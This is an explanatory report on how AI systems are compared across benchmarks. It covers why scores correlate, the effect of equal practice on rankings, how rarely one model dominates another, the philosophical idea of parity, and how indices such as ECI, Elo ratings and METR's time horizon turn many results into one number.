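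This doesn't require a single general ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that human test scores could correlate because different tests use some of the same small skills. Suppose there are N independent skills, and each test uses a random share p of them, all counting equally. Each test then uses pN skills, and two tests have about p²N in common, so:

correlation between two tests ≈ p²N / pN = p

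If every test uses 80% of a set of unrelated skills, the tests will still correlate at about 0.8, and a factor analysis will produce a strong general factor. In a language model, these skills might include reading a table, keeping track of units and following instructions about format.

Whether models have one ability or many overlapping skills may not matter much for ranking them. In both cases, a model's average score would predict its performance on a new task that used the same pool of skills, but not on one that needed skills outside it.

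### Developers' targets and the choice of benchmarks

Developers can choose training text that suits particular tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one method. A program scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to questions from the target benchmarks. The developer then trains a second program to predict those scores, runs it on the whole collection, which is over a thousand times larger, and keeps the highest-scoring documents. A developer who did this for many benchmarks at once could raise scores on all of them together, even if they tested unrelated skills.

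Leaderboards give developers a reason to prepare for the tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* models developers as players in a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer could always do better by preparing differently while the others change nothing.

Controlled experiments suggest that improving a model's score on one test doesn't always improve its scores on similar tests. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) examined how benchmark scores changed when researchers varied the mix of training data. Scores on some benchmarks did not rise and fall with scores on others in the same category. We would expect this in a contingent world, but some of the models had only 240 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and leading models may behave differently.

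Benchmarks are not a random sample of tasks. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that they depend heavily on the models they are supposed to measure. Their makers choose tasks that current models can partly do, and evaluators drop tests that no longer distinguish between models. A test that ranked the best-known models in a surprising order might look faulty and never become popular, which would leave tests that agree. Epoch AI suspects that tests on which top models do badly attract more attention, which may make the popular tests agree less.

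The *ADELE technical blog* objects that factor analyses, including Epoch's, use too narrow a range of benchmarks, mostly reasoning and mathematics. The criticism is fair, because the picture puzzles mentioned earlier suggest that models may have abilities these benchmarks miss. The blog also calls it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their performance is jagged. But jaggedness is judged against what people find hard, so even a model with a single underlying ability could perform jaggedly.

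### Giving every model the same practice

Some models have had more training than others on the kinds of questions a test contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task", and it can happen without a model seeing the actual questions. They argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because it had more of this training, and propose giving every model the same relevant training before testing it.

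In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained a copy of every model on the same practice questions, making 1,464 copies in total. They then compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models before and after this training.

Average agreement between benchmarks, measured with Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs of models before practice and 88% after. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

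Equal practice strengthened the agreement between scores on different tests. It should have weakened the agreement if scores had agreed only because some developers prepared for every test and others for none. This is evidence against developers' preparation as the main cause of the correlations, at least in these models, and suggests that uneven preparation had been making the rankings differ from test to test. The models' order also seems to have existed before the practice. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before the practice generally did better on the benchmarks after it.

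However, the experiment can't separate a single ability from the general benefits of size. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scores on the first component rose with the amount of computation used in training. Zhang and colleagues also used mostly multiple-choice tests and excluded some benchmarks on which practice often failed to help. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading systems or to long tasks with software tools.

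Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's present performance from its potential, meaning how well it does after practice. In their experiment, ranking models by potential came much closer to a single order than ranking them by present performance. In the invented example, if Cedar leads Ash at office work only because of practice, Ash might overtake it after the same training and would then dominate it, though the two are incomparable today. Potential matters to someone choosing a model to train further, while someone using a model as it is needs to know its present performance.

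*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a way to give models practice without a separate set of training questions. A model first practises on one question with a known answer. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and the training rewards the most common answer, without using the answer key. After this practice, the rank correlation between models' scores on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. To check that models weren't just adapting to the questions they practised on, Wang and Heckel trained some on half of another test, and the scores on the two halves were almost the same.

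They also compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. The reported scores of those versions were about 27 points higher on average, but the gap almost disappeared after every model had the same practice. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers and kept its advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But the original model may have learned the same skill as the improved versions, rather than shown one it already had, because practising mathematics with rewards is much like the training those versions had already received. In either case, a short period of practice removed a large difference in scores, so a model's current scores across tests can depend heavily on what its developers chose to train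 it on.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation makes a prediction that researchers could test.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Training one skill improves unrelated skills |
| Newer and larger models | Scores barely correlate among models of the same age and size |
| Shared training text | Scores correlate less among models trained on very different text |
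| Work on every popular benchmark | Scores on tasks that no developer prepared for don't follow the general ranking |
| Choice of benchmarks | Tests of randomly chosen tasks correlate less than popular benchmarks do |

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for, and checking whether its scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced one candidate in July, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience. The systems struggled with it, and if they all do about equally badly, their scores will be too close together to show whether the usual ranking holds.

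A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on different skills and then give every copy the same wide range of tests. Training in law would also improve coding if the two skills depend on a shared underlying ability, but would otherwise improve little besides law. Comparing models on public leaderboards can't settle this, because they differ in size, age, training text and purpose. Academic researchers can run the experiment on small models, but only the leading developers can run it on their largest ones.

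When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available to help predict its scores. Zhu notes that hiding all four together would be a stricter test. If scores on academic questions still predicted the economic ones well, that would suggest a broad common ability rather than separate skills for separate kinds of work. The scores might still agree only because the benchmarks resemble one another, and comparing the predictions with performance in real jobs would help rule that out.

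Researchers could also repeat the equal-practice experiment on recent models of the same size. If the rankings still agreed closely, size could not be the reason. Researchers can do this now with open models, but Zhang and colleagues point out that some commercial providers don't make it easy for outsiders to train their models.

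## Does strong correlation put every pair of systems in order?

Strong correlation does not put every pair of systems in order. One system dominates another only if it wins or ties on every test, so each extra test gives the weaker system another chance to prevent this. If scores on twelve tests correlate at 0.79 on average, as Zhu found on a 2026 leaderboard, the chance that one of two randomly picked systems dominates the other is only about 42%.

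### Two tests

This estimate assumes that scores follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) and that every pair of tests has the same correlation r. It also assumes that the two systems are independent random picks from the same population and never tie exactly. The difficulty of the tests and the spread of their scores don't affect the estimate, because dominance depends only on which system is ahead on each test.

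Call the systems A and B, and subtract B's score from A's on each test. These differences average zero and correlate at r, just as the scores do. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, cite a formula by the statistician William Sheppard for the chance that two such differences are both positive:

P(A leads on both tests) = 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

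B is equally likely to lead on both. In all other cases each system leads on one test, so:

P(each leads on one test) = 1/2 − arcsin(r) / π = arccos(r) / π

Two unrelated tests rank 50% of pairs of systems in opposite orders. This share falls to 21% at a correlation of r = 0.79 and is still 10% at r = 0.95.

### More than two tests

If the tests are unrelated, system A has a 1/2^k chance of beating system B on all k of them, and B has the same chance of beating A. The chance that one dominates the other is therefore 2/2^k, or 1 in 2,048 for twelve tests. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) gives the same formula for options judged on several objectives, and notes that positive correlation raises the chance of dominance.

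At r = 0.5 the answer is exactly 2/(k + 1). To prove this, we can write the difference between A and B on test i as S + Uᵢ, where S is the same on every test and Uᵢ is specific to test i. The correlation between the differences on any two tests is the share of their variance that comes from S. Here that share is half, so S and each Uᵢ have the same distribution.

A leads on every test exactly when every Uᵢ is greater than −S, so that −S is the smallest of the k + 1 values. Because S is symmetric around zero, −S has the same distribution as S. The k + 1 values are therefore independent draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the smallest, so A leads on every test with probability 1/(k + 1). B has the same chance, so the probability that one of the two systems leads on every test is 2/(k + 1), or about 15% for twelve tests.

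For other positive correlations, Pinasco and colleagues give an integral that they credit to Steck. Doubling it to cover both systems gives:

P(one dominates) = 2 × the average of [Φ(Z√(r / (1 − r)))]^k

Z is a standard normal random number, and Φ(x) is the chance that such a number falls below x. Z measures how far A is ahead in whatever the tests have in common. For a given Z, the expression inside the square brackets is A's chance of winning any one test, and raising it to the power k gives A's chance of winning them all. The formula gives these results.

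| Correlation between every pair of tests | 2 tests | 4 tests | 12 tests | 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13% | 0.05% | almost 0% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.79 | 79% | 62% | 42% | 28% |

For any correlation below 1, the chance that one system in a pair beats the other on every test keeps falling towards zero as tests are added. With twelve tests, the correlation would have to be above 0.99 for nine in ten pairs to be ordered this way.

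Even when correlation is strong, most of the pairs that have an order are far apart. At r = 0.79 on twelve tests, a system that leads another by half a standard deviation on the general factor dominates it only 3% of the time. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of a system from the average.) This rises to 34% with a lead of one standard deviation and 96% with a lead of two.

Real scores only roughly meet the assumptions. Correlations differ between pairs of tests, and scores bunch near a test's maximum. Random error also lowers correlations a little. With the reliability of 0.97 that Ilić and Gignac found for their AI tests, a measured correlation of 0.79 implies an underlying correlation of about 0.81, at which one system would dominate the other in about 45% of pairs.

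The choice of systems matters much more. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) compared 295 open models on twelve benchmarks. The tests' "effective dimensionality", which is 1 if they all correlate perfectly and 12 if they are unrelated, was 2.11 for all the models and 4.80 for the half with the highest average scores. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, effective dimensionality is k/(1 + (k − 1)r²), so these values imply correlations of about 0.65 and 0.37. At those correlations, one system would beat the other on all twelve tests in 27% of all pairs but only 8% of pairs from the top half.

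Some of that drop is automatic, because picking models with similar averages removes much of what made their scores rise together. But people who choose between leading systems are comparing models within this narrower group, so 42% is probably too high for them.

### How an extra test changes the order

As noted in the first section, one new test can end a system's dominance over another. But once two systems have each beaten the other on some test, adding tests can't make either one dominant, because both results stay in the collection and each rules out dominance by the system that lost.

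An extra test can create dominance only between two systems that tied on every earlier test. Both effects appear in *PerfArena* (2026), which has one of the few published dominance counts for current models. It asked 13 models to write programs and measured the running time, energy use and peak memory of the programs that worked. It defines one model as dominating another if the first is significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none.

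GPT-6 Astra dominated 11 of the other 12 models on a set of LeetCode programming problems, and 10 of them on a second set. These counts are much higher than expected from the calculation, for several reasons. There were only three measures, and two of them, running time and energy use, ranked the models almost identically. Memory use barely differed between models on the LeetCode problems. Differences that weren't significant counted as ties. Astra was also the best of the 13 models rather than one picked at random.

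*PerfArena* also reports each model's cost per correct solution, but leaves it out of the dominance count. If cost were added as a fourth measure, Astra would dominate seven models on LeetCode instead of 11. Astra's correct solutions cost 1.1 cents each, and five of the 11 models were cheaper, so those five pairs would become incomparable. Claude Opus 5.5 tied with Astra on the first three measures but cost 1.5 cents per correct solution, so Astra would dominate it.

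### How often averages hide reversals

No comparable count seems to exist for general capability, but a study of leaderboards gives indirect evidence. Oh (2026), in *Position*, took ten public benchmarks that each average scores over many tasks, in areas from language and speech to time-series forecasting. For each benchmark, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models (14 on two of the benchmarks), which makes 1,702 pairs. In each pair, the model with the better average had to pass three tests:

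- Its average lead must be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across tasks.
- It must win more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the order must require removing more than 20% of the tasks, starting with those that favour it most.

A comparison is "fragile" if the better-scoring model fails at least one of these.

| Share of pairs that fail | MMLU (57 subjects) | LiveBench (21 tasks) | All ten benchmarks |
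|---|---|---|---|
| Size of lead | 23% | 22% | 26% |
| Share of tasks won | 34% | 39% | 38% |
| Removal of tasks | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| At least one | 39% | 44% | 52% |

MMLU and LiveBench are the two benchmarks that test language models on text. Their rankings are steadier than most of the others, but around four in ten comparisons are still fragile.

Oh didn't count the pairs in which one model dominates the other, but dominance is far stricter than any of Oh's three tests. Without ties, a model must win every task to dominate another. On average, the model with the better mean score won about 70% of MMLU subjects and 64% of LiveBench tasks. Many pairs that pass all three tests must therefore be incomparable.

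The MMLU results also match the calculation about close rivals. Fragile comparisons made up 53% of pairs among the top 10 models but only 20% among the top 60, where more pairs are far apart. Using more subjects didn't reduce the share of fragile comparisons, which was 30% with 7 subjects and 39% with all 57.

### Single questions

If we treat every question as a separate test, almost no system does at least as well as another on all of them. Suppose each question carries an independent 1% chance that a weaker model succeeds where a stronger one fails. On a benchmark of 615 questions, the chance that this never happens is 0.99^615, or about 0.2%.

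Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested three models on 615 questions from business school cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.4%, GPT-5.4 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 81.6%. Taking the best of the three scores on each question gave 92.8%. This is higher than Sonnet's average, so at least one of the other models must have beaten Sonnet on some questions. Sonnet must also have beaten that model on others, because its average was higher, so the two are incomparable.

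The gain of more than four points overstates how much the models complement one another, because an AI judge marked the answers and the best of three noisy marks is higher on average than a single mark, even if the models are equally good. Still, all three models scored 70% or less on only 43 questions, so one model often included what another missed.

Even a much better system will miss some question that a weaker one gets right, so it means little that two systems are incomparable at the level of single questions. Grouping the questions into tests removes many of these reversals, and putting them all into one test removes the rest. The number of incomparable pairs therefore depends partly on how finely we divide the tasks, and nobody has found a natural unit for dividing them.

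### Incomparable, tied or badly measured

Two systems can also lack a clear order because they are equally good, or because the test is too small to tell them apart. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studies the second problem on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, re-ranked the models on each one, and grouped models whose likely ranks overlapped.

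Thirteen models were in the leading group. The top two each came first in only about 30% of the samples, and the third came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues stress that sharing a group means the order is unresolved, not that the models are equally good. The thirteen are still comparable in this report's sense, because on a single benchmark any two models' true scores are either equal or one is higher.

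More tasks of the same kind would help to tell the cases apart. If the problem is measurement error, the gap between the two systems will settle at a value other than zero. If the systems are tied, the gap will shrink towards zero. If they are incomparable, there will be at least two gaps in opposite directions, and these will become clearer.

Measurement error can also make two systems look incomparable when one is actually better on every test. Suppose A is truly better than B on each of the twelve tests by one standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap. If the errors are independent, A will score higher on all twelve only 13% of the time. If its true lead is two standard errors, it will do so 76% of the time. A single narrow reversal is therefore weak evidence that two systems are incomparable, especially when there are many tests.

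### The small-improvement argument and parity

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in comparing things that are good in different ways, such as careers or works of art. People usually assume that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. The small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang developed in different forms, challenges this assumption.

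Suppose you are choosing between a career in law and one in music, and after careful thought neither seems better. If the law firm then offers slightly more money, the law career improves, but it may still not seem better than the music career. If the two had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. So the original careers were not equally good, even though neither was better.

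Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang, in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), argued instead that they can stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her main argument starts from the claim that Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that a small improvement in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Yet neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and the small-improvement argument suggests that they are not equally creative either, so they must be on a par.

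One objection is that one of the careers may be better and we just don't know which. John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, there may be no definite answer to whether one career is better, and we would not need a fourth relation to describe this. Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily, but that settling a hard choice this way would leave something important unresolved. Critics can also reject the step from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, since many steps that look harmless can add up to a change that matters.

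"Incomparable" means something weaker in this report than in that debate. Ash and Cedar, the invented systems from the first section, are incomparable because each beats the other on at least one test. One of them might still be more capable overall, or they might be on a par. The dominance calculations show only that ranking most pairs requires some basis other than dominance.

The small-improvement argument casts doubt on treating equal averages as equal capability. Birch and Cedar both average 65 across mathematics, coding and office work. If Cedar improved by one point at office work, its average would rise to 65.3, ahead of Birch's. Someone who couldn't say which system was more capable before the change would probably be no more certain after it.

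### Ignoring small reversals

Dominance can seem too strict for practical use. If one system is 20 points ahead on eleven tests and half a point behind on the twelfth, most people would call it more capable. We can allow for such small deficits with a tolerance margin, ranking system A above system B if A leads by more than the margin on at least one test and never trails by more than the margin.

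With twelve tests that correlate at 0.79, ignoring reversals of up to a quarter of a standard deviation raises the share of ordered pairs from 42% to 54%, and ignoring reversals of up to half a standard deviation raises it to 67%. In the remaining third of pairs, each system would still beat the other on at least one test by more than half a standard deviation. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is more than 10 points, a margin few users would call negligible.

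Patel and colleagues give a more favourable example, with scores for three models in 16 business disciplines. If any difference in score counts, each model beats each of the others in at least one discipline. Counting only differences of more than 4 points puts one pair in order, with GPT-5.4 above Gemini. Sonnet would rank above both, except that each beats it by more than 4 points in international business, which has only 7 questions. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's score on all 615 questions is about 1.3 points either way, which implies about 12 points either way on 7 questions.

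If we keep only the 11 disciplines with at least 20 questions, the 4-point margin ranks all three models, with Sonnet first, GPT-5.4 second and Gemini third. Sonnet's place above GPT-5.4 depends on leads of 4.7 points in general management and 4.1 in leadership, so a 5-point margin would leave the two models unranked again. A margin works well here partly because all the tests involve the same kind of work. It would probably rank fewer pairs on tests as different as coding and image understanding.

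Unlike strict dominance, a margin can also produce a circular order, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Here are three more invented systems to compare using a margin of 5 points.

| System | Mathematics | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fir | 54 | 64 | 64 |
| Hazel | 58 | 58 | 68 |

Elm ranks above Fir because it leads by 6 points at mathematics and trails by only 4 on the other tests. Fir ranks above Hazel in the same way, with a 6-point lead at coding. But Hazel ranks above Elm, with an 8-point lead at office work and deficits of only 2 points elsewhere. Each small reversal is easy to ignore on its own, but ignoring all of them leaves no system at the top. Averaging the three scores would rank Hazel first, Fir second and Elm last, but that reverses two of the three comparisons based on the margin.

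## How do capability indices give each system one number?

Dominance leaves most closely matched systems unranked, so a complete ranking requires combining results from different tests. A capability index turns many benchmark scores into a single number. Every index relies on an assumption about how scores on different tests relate to one another, and that assumption also determines what a gap between two systems means.

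### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. It resembles item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Every system gets one number, its capability C. Every benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they predict a score:

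expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. The expected score is 50% when the system's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and it approaches 100% far above that point and 0% far below it.

The slope controls how quickly the score rises in between. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the intuition. If all of a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, it sharply separates systems near that level but gives little information about the rest. If the questions range from easy to hard, it covers more systems but separates each pair less clearly.

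Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, which is 4.6 points above the benchmarks' difficulty. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.97, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.97), or 72%. The same calculation gives 59% on WeirdML.

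| System | ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 72% | 59% |
| A system ten points above GPT-5 | 160 | 96% | 76% |

### Joining tests that no system took together

The method doesn't need a score for every system on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A system with scores on two benchmarks links them, and a chain of such links can connect benchmarks that have no systems in common.

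Here are two invented systems, Oak and Pine, and three tests that each have a slope of 1. Oak took only the first two tests, and Pine took only the last two. The figures in brackets are predictions.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 88% | 50% | (12%) |
| Pine | (95%) | 73% | 27% |

Oak's 50% on Test 2 means that its capability equals that test's difficulty, and its 88% on Test 1 puts it two units above Test 1. Pine is one unit above Test 2 and one unit below Test 3. Test 3 is therefore two units harder than Test 2 and four units harder than Test 1, although no system took both Test 1 and Test 3. Pine is one unit more capable than Oak.

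With real data the slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy, so a computer estimates all the unknowns at once. Ho and colleagues' program searched for the 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes that minimized the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

A chain like this works only if the tests measure much the same thing. If Test 3 requires interpreting images well and the other two don't, Oak's results don't show how well it would do on that test, and the prediction of 12% could be far off.

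### Setting the scale

The scores determine only the relative positions of systems and benchmarks. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old and easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capable than a score of 130.

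According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the public index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch first rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and corrects for known errors in the questions. If a model has results at several effort settings, Epoch uses the best result. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, since scores near the extremes give little information about its position on the scale.

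Epoch now fits the formula with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every system except the two anchor models, whose values are fixed by definition. For Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists an ECI of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the intervals for newer models are about as wide, the two-point lead of GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1 could easily be due to error. Epoch also refits all the data together, so an old model's ECI can change when Epoch adds benchmarks to the index, even if nobody has retested the model.

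Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI. In April 2026, it revised the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on that model's abilities and safety, to distinguish its "internal fork of ECI" from the public leaderboard (Anthropic, 2026). The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the internal version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results connect those benchmarks to the public ones, so a score of 155 on one index does not mean the same as 155 on the other.

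### How well one number reproduces the scores

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes a system, and say they used one for simplicity. To test the formula, they repeatedly left out a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions explained 86% of the variance in the omitted scores and were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

Some of that success is easy to achieve, because knowing a benchmark's difficulty is enough to predict that most systems will do well on WinoGrande and badly on advanced mathematics. Within a single benchmark, only differences in capability can explain why some systems score higher than others. The fitted formula explained an average of 71% of the variance within benchmarks that had more than 25 scores, and 81% within those that had more than 40.

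An error of 10 percentage points is large compared with the gaps between leading systems. Suppose two systems are two ECI points apart, one just above WeirdML's difficulty and one just below. The formula gives the stronger system a lead of 4 percentage points on WeirdML. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the weaker system will score higher about 39% of the time. With a gap of ten ECI points, the expected lead is 20 percentage points, and the chance that the weaker system scores higher falls to about 8%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope, that chance is about 23% for a two-point gap and well under 1% for a ten-point gap.

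Some of the errors are systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images. The pattern matches the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found with principal component analysis, though the two analyses used essentially the same data.

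They also checked whether developers inflate the index by preparing for benchmarks. They compared benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, less than three months of progress at the rate they measured for leading models. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, so this is not good evidence of inflation. But publishing results on a benchmark is only a rough sign that a developer prepared for it.

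A model that is excellent in one field can have a low ECI. Suppose a system scores 95% on a mathematics test and 15% on three other tests, all with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. A single capability value has to account for all four scores, so the least-squares fit predicts the average score, 35%, on every test, which corresponds to an ECI of about 139. The mathematics score alone would imply about 174. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns about such specialists, and Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics ECI of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

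Missing scores can also make the ECI's ranking disagree with dominance. One system could beat another on every test they both took and still rank below it, because it did badly on tests the other never took.

### Weighted averages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. Version 5.0.1 gives each of four categories a quarter of the weight, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

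| Category | Benchmarks and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The index assumes that a point on one test is always worth the same number of points on another. A point on FrontierCode counts as much as three points on GDP.pdf. AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, produces an Elo rating rather than a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so 100 Elo points become 5 percentage points and add 0.75 to the index. A system would need 15 more percentage points on GDP.pdf to gain as much. People chose these conversion rates, and no measurement shows that they are right.

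The average also counts a rise from 50% to 55% the same as a rise from 90% to 95%, while the ECI's formula counts the second rise as nearly four times as large.

As with Birch and Cedar, the average can hide an uneven profile. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall under version 5.0, but 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

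### Ratings from pairwise votes

The Elo ratings that come from judges' side-by-side comparisons rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a strength s, and:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A is twice as strong as B, A wins two votes out of three. Elo ratings put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 47 points at building 3D scenes, so it should win about 57% of their direct comparisons.

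This method assumes that one strength per system explains every match-up. If A beats B at odds of two to one, and B beats C at three to one, then A must beat C at six to one. This fails if A is weak at what C does well. A rating also depends on the tasks in the comparison and on the judges' tastes. For AA-Briefcase, the judges are AI models, and Artificial Analysis uses a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for differences in how reliable the judges are.

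A high win rate doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in quality. Lewis points out that the best chess programs never lose to people, but few of us would call them infinitely better at chess. If judges became better at noticing small differences, two systems' ratings would move apart even though neither system had changed.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in units of human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

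P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The system's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula is the same as the ECI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty, but METR measures difficulty directly by timing people instead of estimating it from AI systems' scores. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems.

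That assumption doesn't hold everywhere. METR (2026) notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs should generally take longer.

Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A system with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes in visual computer use. A single horizon therefore describes a system's performance on one range of tasks.

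The time horizon is also easy to misread. A system with a five-hour horizon would fail about half of the tasks that take people five hours, so people can't rely on it for every job of that length. The five hours also don't measure how long the system can work alone, since AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people do. METR estimates that measuring the horizon at 99% success would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

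By 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the leading models precisely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even this expanded set as nearly saturated. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Comparisons between models are a little more precise because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

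A model's horizon can even fall when its results improve. When Lewis edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The edited model does at least as well as the real one on every task, yet ranks below it. A weighted average with positive weights can't fall when results improve this way, and neither can the ECI as long as the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes stay fixed.

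### What does a gap of ten points mean?

The answer depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race, for example, don't show whether the winner was a minute or an hour ahead. On an interval scale, equal gaps represent equal differences, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one object is twice as long as another.

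Each index gives its gaps a precise meaning in terms of scores, votes or time.

| Index | Gap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 10 points | Half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 |
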